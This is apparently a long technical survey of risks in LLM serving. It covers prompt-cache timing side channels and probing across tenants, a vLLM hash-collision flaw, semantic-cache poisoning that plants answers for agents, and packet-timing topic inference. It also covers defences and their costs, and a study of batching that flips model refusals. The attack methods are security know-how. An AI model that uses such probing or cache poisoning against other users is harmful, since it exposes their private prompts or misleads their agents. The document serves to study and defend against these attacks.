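Song and colleagues also checked 11 commercial services in August 2024 and found signs of caching in seven. They repeated their own requests and looked for faster replies, a method that can detect a cache but not whether strangers share it. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether customers shared a cache in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. In September and October 2024 they examined 17 providers, using random letters as prompts so that a match with a real customer's text was practically impossible.

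For each provider they collected two sets of response times. One came from prompts that nobody had sent before. The other came from prompts whose opening another request had just sent, first from the same user, then from a colleague in the same organisation, and finally from an unrelated account. If the provider did not share a cache at that level, the two sets would follow the same distribution. They compared them with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

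$$D=\max_t\left[F_{\text{hit}}(t)-F_{\text{miss}}(t)\right]$$

Here F(t) is the share of replies that arrived within time t. A large D means that replies to prompts with a repeated opening were faster than chance would explain. Gu and colleagues reported caching only when the chance of a gap that large without caching was below one in 100 million. They used even stricter limits when they ran several tests, so false alarms are very unlikely. For the chat models, one test cost between $1.69 and $8.44, so customers could afford to run such audits.

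They detected caching at eight providers and sharing across unrelated accounts at seven: Microsoft's Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. The eighth, Anthropic, shared caches only within an organisation, as its documentation stated. OpenAI's chat model also shared caches only within an organisation. The sharing across accounts detected at OpenAI and Azure involved the same embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search.

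The audit also revealed a design detail that OpenAI had not disclosed. Its embedding model reused work when two prompts began the same way but ended differently, which is possible only if the model's processing of each token doesn't depend on later tokens. Gu and colleagues concluded that the model had the same general design as a chat model.

Gu and colleagues notified the providers in October 2024 and gave them at least 60 days before publishing. At least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed its embedding model before the paper came out. The paper does not list every provider that acted, so customers of the unlisted providers could not tell from it whether sharing had stopped.

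In this audit, failing to detect caching is weaker evidence than detecting it. DeepSeek reports in each reply how many tokens came from its cache, so Gu and colleagues knew their requests had hit the cache, but they found no significant difference in response times. Song and colleagues had found a clear difference at DeepSeek using documents several times longer. The nine providers where the audit detected no caching may therefore include some that do cache prompts. One of the nine is Together AI, which one of the audit's authors co-founded. The team says it tested Together AI in the same way as the others.

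Gu and colleagues also tried to extract prompts but could not do so in practice, because they could not reliably detect one additional cached token and a single mistake ruins every later guess. Repeating a measurement is difficult because the first attempt puts the attacker's own guess into the cache. They considered the extraction attack by Song and colleagues unlikely to be a real threat at the time, since it ran locally without network delays, relied on knowing what kind of prompt to expect, and cleared the cache between measurements. Song and colleagues chose not to try clearing caches on live services because it could have disrupted other users. The document experiment worked over the internet and did not need to extract anything, so it avoids the objection about network delays and the difficulty of extraction.

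### How competing load blurs the signal

Timing tests are easiest on a quiet machine. In September 2026 Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured the signal on a vLLM server that real people were using, and added artificial requests to compete with the test. The study summarises the strength of the signal as

$$d=\frac{\bar{t}_{\text{miss}}-\bar{t}_{\text{hit}}}{s}$$

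which is the average time saved by a cache hit divided by s, the typical spread of the times. With only the real users' traffic, d was 0.78. When two programs began sending requests continuously, it fell to 0.21. Four or eight programs lowered it a little further, but not by a statistically detectable amount.

Caching still saved work under load. The most likely explanation is that queues and changing batches made response times vary more. If the time saved stayed the same, their spread must have grown about 3.7-fold. Averaging out that much extra noise would take nearly 14 times as many independent measurements.

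In a further experiment, Abu Bakar measured how often a cached request was faster than an uncached one when one of each was picked at random. Chance alone would give 50%. The figure was 65.0% with no added load, 53.1% when artificial requests overlapped with about 61% of the test, and 57.4% when they overlapped with nearly all of it. The pattern reappeared when Abu Bakar alternated the conditions to rule out changes over the day. Irregular load may disturb the signal more than steady load, but Abu Bakar did not examine the scheduler, so this explanation is a guess.

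The collapse also occurred when two machines ran the model together, with d falling from 3.42 to 0.51. Two small trials with SGLang were inconclusive, partly because SGLang shared its hardware with the busy vLLM server. The baseline d, measured without artificial load, also varied. It was 1.13 in the first trial, 0.78 in the second and 0.30 in a later one, and Abu Bakar could not control what the real users were doing. *CacheSolidarity* (2026) likewise found that the signal depends on load, model size, prompt length and GPU type.

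A success rate measured on an idle laboratory machine probably overstates what an attacker could do to a real service at a busy hour. But a provider that tests at midday and finds no leak has learned little about the risk at four in the morning, when traffic is lighter. Abu Bakar says that load is not a defence, because the operator does not control it and an attacker can wait for a quiet period.

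Abu Bakar also calculated, from the accuracy of single comparisons, that a majority vote over nine comparisons would be right 89.5% of the time with no added load and 56.2% of the time at the worst point. The calculation treats each comparison as fresh, but an outsider's first attempt would put the guess into the cache, as Gu and colleagues had noted. These figures therefore probably overstate the accuracy of this simple method.

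A better method can detect cached text much more reliably in one attempt. In November 2026 Sun and Xiao replayed a public record of production traffic on one vLLM server at up to half its capacity. They measured "advantage", the probability of answering "cached" when the text is cached minus the probability of answering "cached" when it is not. Random guessing scores 0 and a perfect test scores 1. For texts of 256 tokens or more, one attempt had an advantage of at least 0.98. Their test does not depend on how fast the reply to the guess itself arrives, and queueing delays barely affect it.

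These results are compatible with Abu Bakar's, because Abu Bakar tested a simple attacker who compares response times, but they show that passing such a test doesn't prove that a service is safe. Sun and Xiao's method works only when no other request is reaching the machine, which happens less often as traffic grows. For several machines, different GPUs or a larger model, Sun and Xiao report results only for texts of 4,096 tokens or more, where the advantage ranged from 0.66 to 1.00. They ran the experiments on their own servers against simulated victims, not on a commercial service.

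### Where providers now draw the boundary

The large providers have responded mainly by limiting who shares a cache. The table shows what they say in their current documentation.

| Service | Who can reuse a cached prompt | How long an entry lasts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, recent models | The same organisation, within one processing region | At least 30 minutes, or 12 hours if the developer pays more |
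| Claude on Anthropic's own service, Claude Platform on AWS and Microsoft Foundry | The same workspace | At least 5 minutes, or 1 hour if the developer pays more |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | The same organisation | As above |
| Claude on Google Cloud | The same organisation, according to Anthropic; the same project, according to Google | As above |

Anthropic and Google Cloud differ on whether prompt caches for Claude on Google Cloud are isolated by organisation or by project. An organisation can have many projects. Google's page may be out of date, since it lists no Claude model newer than the 4.5 generation. Until the two companies agree, a customer that uses projects to keep departments apart should assume that caches are isolated only by organisation.

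Cache entries now last longer than when researchers first studied these leaks. Zheng and colleagues reported that OpenAI kept them for 5 to 10 minutes in 2024. OpenAI now guarantees at least 30 minutes on its recent models, and Microsoft keeps them for 24 hours by default on the newer models it sells through Azure. Longer storage saves customers money but gives anyone who shares the cache more time to check whether it contains a particular text.

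An observer who shares a cache with others may not need to time responses. OpenAI and Anthropic report how many tokens of each request came from the cache, because they charge less for those tokens. This count is free of the noise that server load adds to response times. It goes to the developer who holds the account, and an application's end users normally can't see it. But a developer who passes it on, or a company whose departments share an account, exposes it to people who may not be entitled to know what others have sent.

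OpenAI warns about this risk, which it calls "cache-hit probing", and lets developers attach an optional key to each request so that customers or users with different keys do not reuse each other's entries. Sun and Xiao point to relays and resellers, which buy access through one account and resell it to many people. They report seeing relays in production that merge their clients' identities, so the provider cannot tell that it is serving different people.

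The strictest arrangement is a separate cache for each person. This loses some of the savings described earlier, and researchers have proposed several compromises.

### When the cache returns the wrong entry

A prefix cache treats two different texts as identical if they produce the same hash. The prefix cache in vLLM used Python's built-in hash function. *CVE-2025-25183 Detail*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that a change in Python 3.12 had made one input to the hash predictable, which made it more feasible to construct a colliding prompt on purpose. If that prompt reached the cache first, the model would answer another user's request using results computed from different text.

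MITRE's *CVE-2025-25183*, the original record of the flaw, lists no known workaround and no known exploitation. Version 0.7.2 of vLLM fixed it.

Such a collision was very unlikely to happen by accident. CIRCL's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), a copy of the developers' advisory, estimates one per trillion requests for a cache of 50,000 prompts averaging 300 tokens. The arithmetic is easy to check. At 16 tokens per block, each prompt has about 19 blocks and the cache holds about 940,000. If the hash can take 2⁶⁴ values with equal probability, the chance that one of a new request's blocks matches a stored block by accident is about

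$$\frac{19\times940{,}000}{2^{64}}\approx10^{-12}$$

A service with a billion requests a day and a cache of that size would have an accidental collision roughly once every three years. The danger was therefore that someone would cause one deliberately. cside listed a collision between cache keys as a possible cause of Claude's strange replies in June 2026. Widely used software had contained this kind of flaw, but nobody has shown that Anthropic's software did.

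A correct cache match can also change the output slightly. When Gu and colleagues sent the same prompt to OpenAI's embedding model several times, the noticeably faster replies contained values that differed from the usual ones by roughly 0.00001 to 0.0001. They suspected that the cache stored its contents at lower precision. Differences this small hardly matter for search, but in a chat model they could occasionally change a word if two candidates for the next token were almost equally likely.

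Semantic caches are more prone to wrong matches, because matching different texts is their purpose. Such a cache converts each question into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and returns a stored answer whenever the distance between the new embedding z and an old one z′ is below a limit:

$$d(z,z')<\delta$$

Two questions can be close by this measure and still need different answers. "Can I take this medicine while pregnant?" and "Can I take this medicine while breastfeeding?" share nearly all their words. A smaller δ prevents more of these false matches but also yields fewer matches overall, so the cache saves less.

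An attacker can also exploit this property. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) compares a semantic key to a fuzzy hash, because it has to group similar inputs that an ordinary hash function should scatter. Its experiments show that an attacker who shares a cache with a victim can make the victim receive an answer the attacker chose, and that the attack transfers between embedding models. The damage can spread when the victim is an agent, because the agent may plan its next steps or call a tool based on the planted answer.

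The vLLM developers could fix their flaw without changing which prompts the cache was meant to match, but a semantic cache has no equivalent fix because it is useful precisely for matching prompts that differ. *LaCache* (2026) therefore treats the problem as a trade-off between resisting planted answers and saving work. It reports a redesigned cache that blocked every attempt of one kind of attack and ran about as fast as an unprotected cache. This is encouraging, but the result doesn't cover other kinds of attack. Switching off the semantic cache stops all of these attacks, but the operator then has to run the model for every question.

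Semantic caches also leak through timing. In Song and colleagues' tests of GPTCache, an attacker detected private details in another user's request 81.4% of the time with one attempt and 95.4% with five, at false-alarm rates of about 5%. An operator who shares a semantic cache across customers therefore risks both giving them wrong answers and revealing to them what others have asked.

### Leaks that need no shared cache

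Someone who can watch a user's encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a Wi-Fi network, can learn about a conversation without an account on the service. Encryption hides the words but not the size or arrival time of each packet, and a service that streams its reply sends a few tokens at a time. In one of the earlier attacks that Gu and colleagues list, Weiss and colleagues (2024) used packet sizes to work out the length of each token, which let them reconstruct 29% of an assistant's replies and infer the topic of 55%. Carlini and Nasr (2024) used timing. Many services speed up their replies with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, so predictable text arrives in quicker bursts. On open-source systems, Carlini and Nasr identified the topic of a conversation, such as medical advice or coding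 help, with more than 90% precision. On ChatGPT and Claude, they could tell certain messages apart or infer the user's language.

In *Whisper Leak* (2025), Microsoft researchers trained classifiers on packet sizes and timing to identify conversations about the legality of money laundering. They tested 28 models from major providers. For many of them, the average precision, the measure Gu and colleagues used, was above 98%. In a simulation with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one on the topic, the classifiers for many models found between 5% and 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random amounts of filler text to the streamed pieces of a reply, and Mistral made a similar change. In the researchers' tests, padding, sending tokens in groups and inserting extra packets each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely.

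## Defences against cache leaks and their cost

If two tenants never share a cache, neither can learn from a fast reply what the other has sent. But the operator's machines must then process any text the tenants have in common separately for each. Several research systems try to avoid some of this repeated processing. Some share only the text they classify as harmless, and one, Mirage, shares everything but delays replies to suspicious requests. In November 2026 Sun and Xiao proved a limit on how much any such system can save its users while hiding what others have sent.

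### One cache per tenant

The usual way to separate tenants is to mix a value called a salt into the hash of a prompt's first block. This changes every later hash too, so identical texts from two tenants no longer match. According to *CacheSolidarity*, vLLM added its optional salt after the disclosure of CVE-2025-46570, a timing leak in its shared cache. KVGov, a design by Addagada, computes each salt from the tenant's authenticated identity and a secret held on the server, so no tenant can work out another's.

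Under Sun and Xiao's definition of security, using a separate cache salt for each account leaks nothing, as long as the account's own behaviour doesn't give its text away. This doesn't protect people who share an account from one another.

Larger cache blocks make it harder to rebuild free text, but they do not replace other defences. Addagada points out that checking for one known value, such as an account number in a standard form, takes a single request whatever the block size.

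How much isolation slows responses depends on whose text repeats, because separate caches prevent reuse only between users. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured reuse in three collections of prompts. In a set of multi-turn chats, reuse of the same user's text came to 31% and reuse of other users' text to 9%. The figures were 7% and 25% in ShareGPT, a collection of chat logs, and zero and 63% in a set of assorted task prompts. With a separate cache for each user, the first token took 2.3% to 8.9% longer to arrive on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and 8.3% to 38.9% longer on the 70-billion-parameter one.

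### A system prompt that a thousand tenants use

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same assistant. Every request opens with the same 2,000-token system prompt, followed by 119 tokens of the company's own text. Let N be the number of companies, S the length of the shared prompt, u the private tokens in each request, and r the number of requests each company sends while the cache still holds the prompt. If no private text repeats, the machines have to process

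$$W_{\text{isolated}}=N(S+ru)\qquad\text{or}\qquad W_{\text{shared}}=S+Nru$$

tokens. If each company sends one request, isolation processes 2,119,000 tokens and sharing the system prompt processes 121,000, about 17 times fewer. If each company sends 20, the totals are 4,380,000 and 2,382,000, and isolation costs less than twice as much. The reason is that isolation recomputes the system prompt once per company, not once per request.

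Keeping a separate cache for each company also means storing the prompt once per company. For the 80-layer model used as an example earlier, one copy takes about 0.66 GB and a thousand copies take 655 GB. A cluster without that much spare memory would delete some copies early and then have to recompute them.

Addagada proposes a middle course called boundary salting, which adds the salt at the point where the tenants' texts begin to differ. If the private text starts in block k, the hash of block j is

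$$h_j=\begin{cases}H(h_{j-1},\ \text{block}_j) & j\neq k\\ H(\text{salt},\ h_{k-1},\ \text{block}_k) & j=k\end{cases}$$

All companies can reuse the cached blocks before block k. From block k onwards, each hash depends on the company's salt, so its private text doesn't match any other company's. Addagada estimates from his earlier measurements on a 2,119-token prompt that the first token would take 41.2 milliseconds if only the 2,000 shared tokens came from the cache. That would keep about 93% of the time saved by caching. With 1,500 shared tokens, he estimates 63%.

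The guarantee is that no timing signal from the private part crosses between tenants. It holds only if somebody puts the boundary in the right place, which Addagada treats as a question of governance, and if the serving engine knows who sent each request, which it normally doesn't. A fast reply still shows that someone has recently used the shared text, which is harmless for a published system prompt but not for one its developer wants to keep secret. The hardware tests measured only the leak. Addagada evaluated the salts in simulation and has not measured boundary salting at all.

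### Sharing only what looks harmless

SafeKV, a system built by Chu and colleagues, separates private from shareable text automatically. It treats every new cache block as private and checks the text in the background. Simple rules look for patterns such as phone numbers, a small language model screens what the rules cannot settle, and a large model handles the few remaining doubtful cases. Other tenants can reuse a block only after it passes. A monitor then watches how tenants use the shared blocks and makes a block private again if its use looks like probing. The team reports that SafeKV reaches up to 2.66 times the throughput of full isolation and cuts the overhead on time to first token by up to 40.58%.

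This protection depends on how well the detector recognises private text. CacheSolidarity could not obtain SafeKV's code, so it rebuilt the system from the published description and estimated that this version protected 96.95% of prompts containing private details. It missed remarks such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which contain no name or number but still reveal something personal. A detector of personal details would also be unlikely to flag a merger agreement, although a rival might only want to know that the agreement exists.

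*CachePrune* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to single tokens. In one set of prompts that included retrieved web passages, users had written only 8.8% of the text, and a standard detector marked 2.3% of the users' text as personal, or 0.2% of the whole. An ordinary prefix cache would still have to stop sharing at the first private token, because a match beyond that token would show that the token matched too. CachePrune cuts the prompt at the private tokens, stores the stretches between them that are at least 128 tokens long, and reuses a stretch wherever the same text appears in a later prompt.

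This kind of reuse is approximate, because results computed after one text are slightly wrong after another. CachePrune corrects for this by recomputing the quarter of the tokens in each stretch that depended most on outside text. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, scores fell from 0.30 to 0.28 on questions about scientific papers and from 0.25 to 0.23 on questions about stories, and stayed at 0.24 on meeting summaries. The losses are small, but an exact prefix match should cause none. A developer who evaluates a model without CachePrune and serves it with CachePrune has tested a slightly different system from the one users will get.

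The guarantee covers only tokens the detector has marked. In the team's tests, an attacker recovered none of them through the cache, guessed 2.2% exactly from the surrounding text and inferred the meaning of 6.4%. When the team simulated a detector that missed up to 20% of private tokens, direct leakage rose.

CacheSolidarity tracks who uses cached text without inspecting its content. It records the identity of each block's first user. When a second user's request matches the block, the system serves the cached block and flags it. Later users can reuse the text up to the flag, but they can't reuse another user's text beyond it. If 1,000 companies share a system prompt, the flag ends up near the end of the shared part without anybody marking the boundary.

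The team proves that an observer's hits and misses do not depend on the content of other users' blocks, with two exceptions. The first is a match on the opening block of a prompt, which has no earlier block to flag. In four collections of real prompts, between 0.01% and 1.35% had private details in that block. The second is a correct guess at the first attempt, before anyone else's reuse has set a flag. A language model that tried to fill in the missing details guessed correctly at the first attempt for 3.24% of prompts on average. That figure is a poor guide to the risk from an observer who already has a whole document and wants to know whether someone else has sent it, because that observer needs only one attempt.

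Another component switches the protection off when heavy load makes hits and misses hard to tell apart. The administrator sets the threshold, and the team suggests a low one for services where speed matters most. This now looks unwise because the method that Sun and Xiao tested is barely affected by queueing delays, so a load that blurs ordinary response times may not hide a hit. They also found that an observer could read the flags, because the flags change how much of a later request comes from the cache. With the protection always on, the observer's advantage was 0.97 to 0.98 out of a possible 1.

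### Making a hit look like a miss

*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) keeps the whole cache shared and changes only the timing of replies. Yan and Zhang reason that someone rebuilding a secret has to try many different continuations of the same text, while an ordinary user does not. Mirage therefore counts the different continuations that each account sends after a sensitive prefix. With the default settings, the first continuation goes through at full speed, and a second soon afterwards triggers a lockdown. During the lockdown, the service holds back each reply until a time that only about 3% of genuine cache misses would exceed, plus a margin. It delays the whole stream by the same amount so that later tokens do not arrive in a burst. Without further attempts, the count falls below the limit again after about 138 seconds.

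The GPU can start on other work during the delay. A sensitive request to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model took 150 milliseconds on a first visit and 418 during an attack. Delaying every sensitive request would have made ordinary visitors wait 417 milliseconds too.

Yan and Zhang prove a lower bound on the number of requests an attacker needs. For near-certain recovery of a secret with H bits of uncertainty, it is roughly

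$$k\ \ge\ N+\frac{H-N}{\delta}$$

where N is the number of requests that escape the delay, counted as revealing one bit each, and δ is the most that a delayed request can reveal, in bits. The proof assumes that all the attempts count against the same prefix, that the gaps between later tokens reveal nothing beyond what the first token's timing does, and that δ bounds the remaining difference between hits and misses. On their smallest model, a trained classifier scored 0.53 at telling the two apart, where 0.5 is guessing, and they convert this into a δ of about 0.06. A 20-bit secret would then need at least 318 requests, compared with 20 if every request revealed a full bit.

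However, another classifier that used only the gaps between tokens scored 0.63 on their 14-billion-parameter model. By the same conversion, δ would be 0.26 and the minimum would fall to 74. Yan and Zhang acknowledge that δ is a measured value that a better classifier could raise.

The bound also does not protect the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a particular document is in the cache. That answer is at most one bit, and the free first request can reveal it. The system counts each logged-in user separately, so colleagues who legitimately share a record do not trigger a lockdown together, but every new account seems to get its own free request.

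### What the defences cost

The table gives the time to the first token. It is safe to compare figures along a row, but mostly not down a column.

| Defence and source | Model and workload | Full sharing | With the defence | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches (Chu and colleagues) | Llama 2, 13B and 70B; users with overlapping prompts | Baseline | Same as isolation | 2.3–8.9% slower (13B); 8.3–38.9% slower (70B) |
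| KVGov, boundary salting (Addagada) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct; 2,000 shared and 119 private tokens | 32.8 ms | 41.2 ms (estimate) | 149.6 ms |
| *CacheSolidarity* | Llama 2, 13B; 10 users, 1,000 requests made from chat logs | Baseline | Within 5–10% of full sharing | Defence up to 30% faster, across all tests |
| CachePrune (Wu and colleagues) | Mistral-7B; questions about scientific papers | Not measured | 273 ms | 797 ms (no reuse at all) |
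| CachePrune (Wu and colleagues) | Mistral-7B; meeting summaries | Not measured | 342 ms | 1,554 ms (no reuse at all) |
| SafeKV (tested by Yan and Zhang) | Llama 3, 8B; 64 tenants sharing one sensitive prefix, 16 requests a second | 542 ms | 1,777 ms | 1,858 ms |
| Mirage (Yan and Zhang) | The same | 542 ms | 611 ms | 1,858 ms |
| Mirage (Yan and Zhang) | The same, at 8 requests a second | 86 ms | 91 ms | 88 ms |

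The CachePrune comparison favours the defence. The baseline never reuses cached text, even a user's own, so it is slower than ordinary isolation. Before each test, the team also loaded the cache with a copy of the prompt in which only the private details differed, so nearly all the other text could match.

The last two rows show that the slowdown from isolation depends heavily on load. At 8 requests a second, isolation was slightly faster than Mirage. At 16 it took three times as long, because the GPU was close to its limit and could not keep up with the repeated work. An operator with spare capacity might hardly notice the slowdown, but it would be severe at the busiest hour.

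Results for the same system also vary between teams. Chu and colleagues found SafeKV much faster than isolation. In the CacheSolidarity team's tests, SafeKV clearly beat isolation only with a 70-billion-parameter model, when the model that checks for private text had its own GPU. Yan and Zhang found that SafeKV matched full sharing on public text but barely improved on isolation when the shared text was sensitive, which is expected because it isolates sensitive text. Both later teams were testing SafeKV as a rival to their own designs.

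### What users can gain from a hidden hit

Tests of these defences mostly time the reply to the request that hit the cache. Sun and Xiao examine the requests queued behind it. When the engine skips part of one request, every request waiting in the queue starts sooner. On an idle test machine, a hit of 1,024 tokens made each of the 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. The timing of those requests revealed that the text was cached, even though they were unrelated to it.

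They therefore require much more of a defence. Everything a tenant can observe from then on, including the timing of later replies, bills and refusals, must look the same whether or not another tenant's text was in the cache. Suppose a service allows an observer an advantage of at most ε in telling the two cases apart. They prove that the average benefit a tenant gets from a text that k other accounts have sent is limited by

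$$\text{benefit}\le R\,k\,\varepsilon$$

where R is the range of whatever measures the benefit, such as response time up to a fixed maximum. If ε is zero, so is the benefit. The reason is that a tenant can benefit only through something it observes, and whatever it observes is also a signal.

The result holds however the provider handles customers' identities, but it covers only tenants that stay within the provider's rate limits. Whether a provider could safely reserve the benefit for larger customers is an open question. The result also assumes that the accounts sharing text do not reveal it through their own behaviour, and that GPU time does not depend on what the text says. The second assumption excludes mixture-of-experts models, where the content determines which parts of the model run.

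In principle, a provider can hide cache hits perfectly and still reduce computation. It would hold each reply until the time it would have been sent if no tenant had reused another's text. The provider would gain idle GPU time, and users would gain nothing. This requires a single machine, exact release times, and replies that do not change with the other requests in the batch. vLLM 0.26 does not guarantee the last of these.

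Even then, the provider knows only roughly how long the skipped work would have taken. To be safe, it must allow for the longest plausible time whenever a hit might have occurred, so on a machine kept busy with prefill, the delays grow with time rather than with the number of hits. In an illustration by Sun and Xiao, these delays cancel out the saving from one 1,024-token hit within 0.4 to 50 seconds, depending on how well the provider can predict prefill times. Random delays also slow replies, and had to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to cut an observer's advantage to 0.1 on an idle machine.

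Sun and Xiao do not discuss Mirage. The two sets of theorems are compatible, because the Mirage proof covers only the reply stream of a request that the system is already delaying. But Yan and Zhang describe Mirage as being as secure as isolation without losing cache reuse, and the limits result rules that out in general. Mirage lets a first visitor reuse, at full speed, cached text that another account may have written, so it must leak some information.

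Lockdown probably does not close the gap either. Mirage does not change the engine's scheduling, and it keeps throughput high by starting the next request at once, so the time saved by a cache hit still shortens the wait for the rest of the queue. Sun and Xiao tested an idealised defence of this kind, in which the reply to the hit itself was indistinguishable from a miss, and an observer still had an advantage of 0.96 to 0.99 on vLLM and SGLang. Nobody has published the same test on Mirage. The figure might differ there, because Yan and Zhang ran SGLang with a scheduler that serves cached prompts first, while the other tests used SGLang's default, which serves requests in order of arrival. Yan and Zhang's results still show that Mirage stops an attacker who times only the replies to the guesses, since the success of three published attacks fell to 0.4% or less.

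The limit is loosest for text that many tenants send. In the example of the 1,000 companies, sharing the system prompt saves each new company about 108 milliseconds. If R is 150 milliseconds, the theorem allows that saving only when kε is at least 0.72. If only one other company used the prompt, an observer could tell with an advantage of at least 0.72 whether that company had sent it, but with 999 others the theorem would allow an advantage as small as 0.0007 for each.

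No published system achieves this. One idea is to share a text only after a secret number of accounts have sent it, but someone with enough accounts could reach that number alone. Sun and Xiao instead recommend a separate salt for each group of users who trust one another, supplied by whichever software layer can identify the groups. They would offer wider sharing only as an explicit option, with the leak disclosed. The assistant's developer could then declare the system prompt public and salt the rest by company. vLLM's current salt applies from the first token, so an operator relying on it must either recompute the system prompt for every company or let the companies share everything.

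## Requests that share a batch or a GPU

Tenants with separate caches still share GPUs, because the serving stack batches their requests together. This can change a reply even without a fault or an attack. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, traces most of the unexplained variation in models' answers to the number of requests in the batch. Other researchers have deliberately made one request interfere with another, though only in the laboratory. Flaws in GPUs and in server software have also let outsiders read data that other people's requests left in memory.

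### Why the same prompt gives different answers

At temperature zero, with no random sampling, a model should give the same reply to the same prompt every time. In practice, replies vary on commercial services, and also on open-source engines such as vLLM running on a user's own machine. Thinking Machines showed that a server gives exactly the same replies when it receives exactly the same requests twice, so a user's reply can vary because of what other users send, which the user can't control. Many engineers had blamed the GPU, which runs thousands of calculations at once and might add up their results in whatever order they finish. That explanation is mostly wrong, because the calculations behind a reply do not depend on which one finishes first.

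The other requests matter because computers round. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. It stores the sum of 1,230 and 23.4 as 1,250, so the order of addition changes the result:

$$(1230+23.4)-1230=20\qquad\text{but}\qquad(1230-1230)+23.4=23.4$$

GPUs keep more digits but have the same problem. Thinking Machines added the same eight numbers in random orders and got 102 different totals.

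A model's calculations consist largely of long sums, which software divides among the GPU's many cores. When a batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. A small batch has too few sums to keep every core busy, so the software splits each sum between several cores and combines the partial totals. This changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the result. Batch size depends on how busy the service is, so one user's reply depends slightly on how many other people are using the service, though none of their text enters the reply.

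Differences this small change a word only when the two most likely tokens are almost tied. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open model, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, with 1,000 tokens per reply. The model gave 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens and diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

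Rounding differences are more likely to change a long reply than a short one. If each token had a 0.1% chance of changing, a 1,000-token reply would have a 63% chance of changing somewhere, and a ten-token reply a 1% chance. The first few words of a reply often determine whether a model refuses, so refusals should be more stable than long answers. Reasoning models lose much of this advantage because they write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version could alter answers significantly. The effect was strongest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference near the start could lead to a different line of reasoning and affect accuracy.

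Most chat services sample at a temperature above zero, so their replies vary even without rounding differences. Those differences matter mainly to people who need to repeat a result. A tester who sees a dangerous answer at temperature zero and cannot reproduce it may wrongly conclude that the test was faulty.

To fix this, Thinking Machines rewrote the kernels, the small programs that run on the GPU, to add numbers in a fixed order whatever the batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. The order of addition must also stay the same whether the engine processes a prompt all at once, in chunks, or partly from the KV cache. Otherwise, caching can change the last digits too. This is another possible reason for the small differences that Gu and colleagues saw in cached results from OpenAI's embedding model, which they attributed to lower-precision storage.

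The fixed order is slower. Producing 1,000 short replies with an 8-billion-parameter model on one GPU took 26 seconds with vLLM's normal kernels, 55 seconds with the first version of the new ones, and 42 seconds after some tuning, which is 61.5% slower than normal. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), engineers who built on this work in SGLang cut the slowdown to 34.35%. At that rate, an operator would need about a third more GPUs for the same traffic, so few operators are likely to offer the fixed order to everyone.

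### How often batching changes a refusal

Rounding could in principle make a model answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse. Little research has measured how often this happens. The main study is *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* by Kadadekar (2026), an independent researcher who knew of no earlier work that had tested this directly.

Kadadekar ran the same prompts at temperature zero in batches of one to 32 and counted "flips", cases where the verdict on a reply changed, for example from refusal to compliance. Some prompts tested safety, using harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards) and questions designed to expose bias. Others tested knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness, to check whether batching affected safety more than these other abilities.

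On three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, an automatic scorer found flips in 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the ordinary questions. One person then read 63 of the apparent flips and judged only 17 to be genuine. Many of the rest were refusals in different words. That lowers the safety-test rate to about 0.16%, close to the rate for ordinary questions, so batching may not have affected safety more than anything else.

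A larger test with 15 models gave similar results. Flips were about as common on safety prompts as on other prompts, with rates on safety prompts ranging from 0% to 2.39% across models. Models switched from complying to refusing in 159 cases and from refusing to complying in 81. Automatic scoring probably inflated these rates. If about three in four flips were false, as in the smaller test, the least stable model's true rate would be about 0.6%.

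Kadadekar could not use the type of safety training a model had received to predict whether it would flip. How often the model's text changed at all when the batch size changed was a much better predictor. Its correlation with the rate of safety flips was 0.91. Operators can use this as a simple first check, because comparing two texts does not require judging whether either is safe.

In another experiment, Kadadekar varied the content of neighbouring requests in batches of eight and found no overall effect on refusals. But the experiment could detect only effects of at least 4.7 percentage points, about 30 times the corrected flip rate. Detecting an effect as small as 0.16 points would require several hundred times as many tests. Kadadekar could also confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, which makes any real effect harder to detect.

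Of the 31 flips in the mixed batches, 28 went towards the unsafe answer. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, a result this lopsided would occur about twice in a million tries. However, some of these flips may come from the same prompt under different conditions, which would make the result less unlikely. Kadadekar does not think the result justifies separating requests by content. It still deserves a larger test, especially since the 15-model test found more changes towards refusal.

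Kadadekar then reran 55 prompts whose verdicts had flipped in the first test. With the standard version of vLLM, 22 flipped again. With batch-invariant kernels like those of Thinking Machines, no verdicts flipped and no text changed. This is good evidence that rounding caused the flips, at least for three small models on one version of vLLM and one type of GPU.

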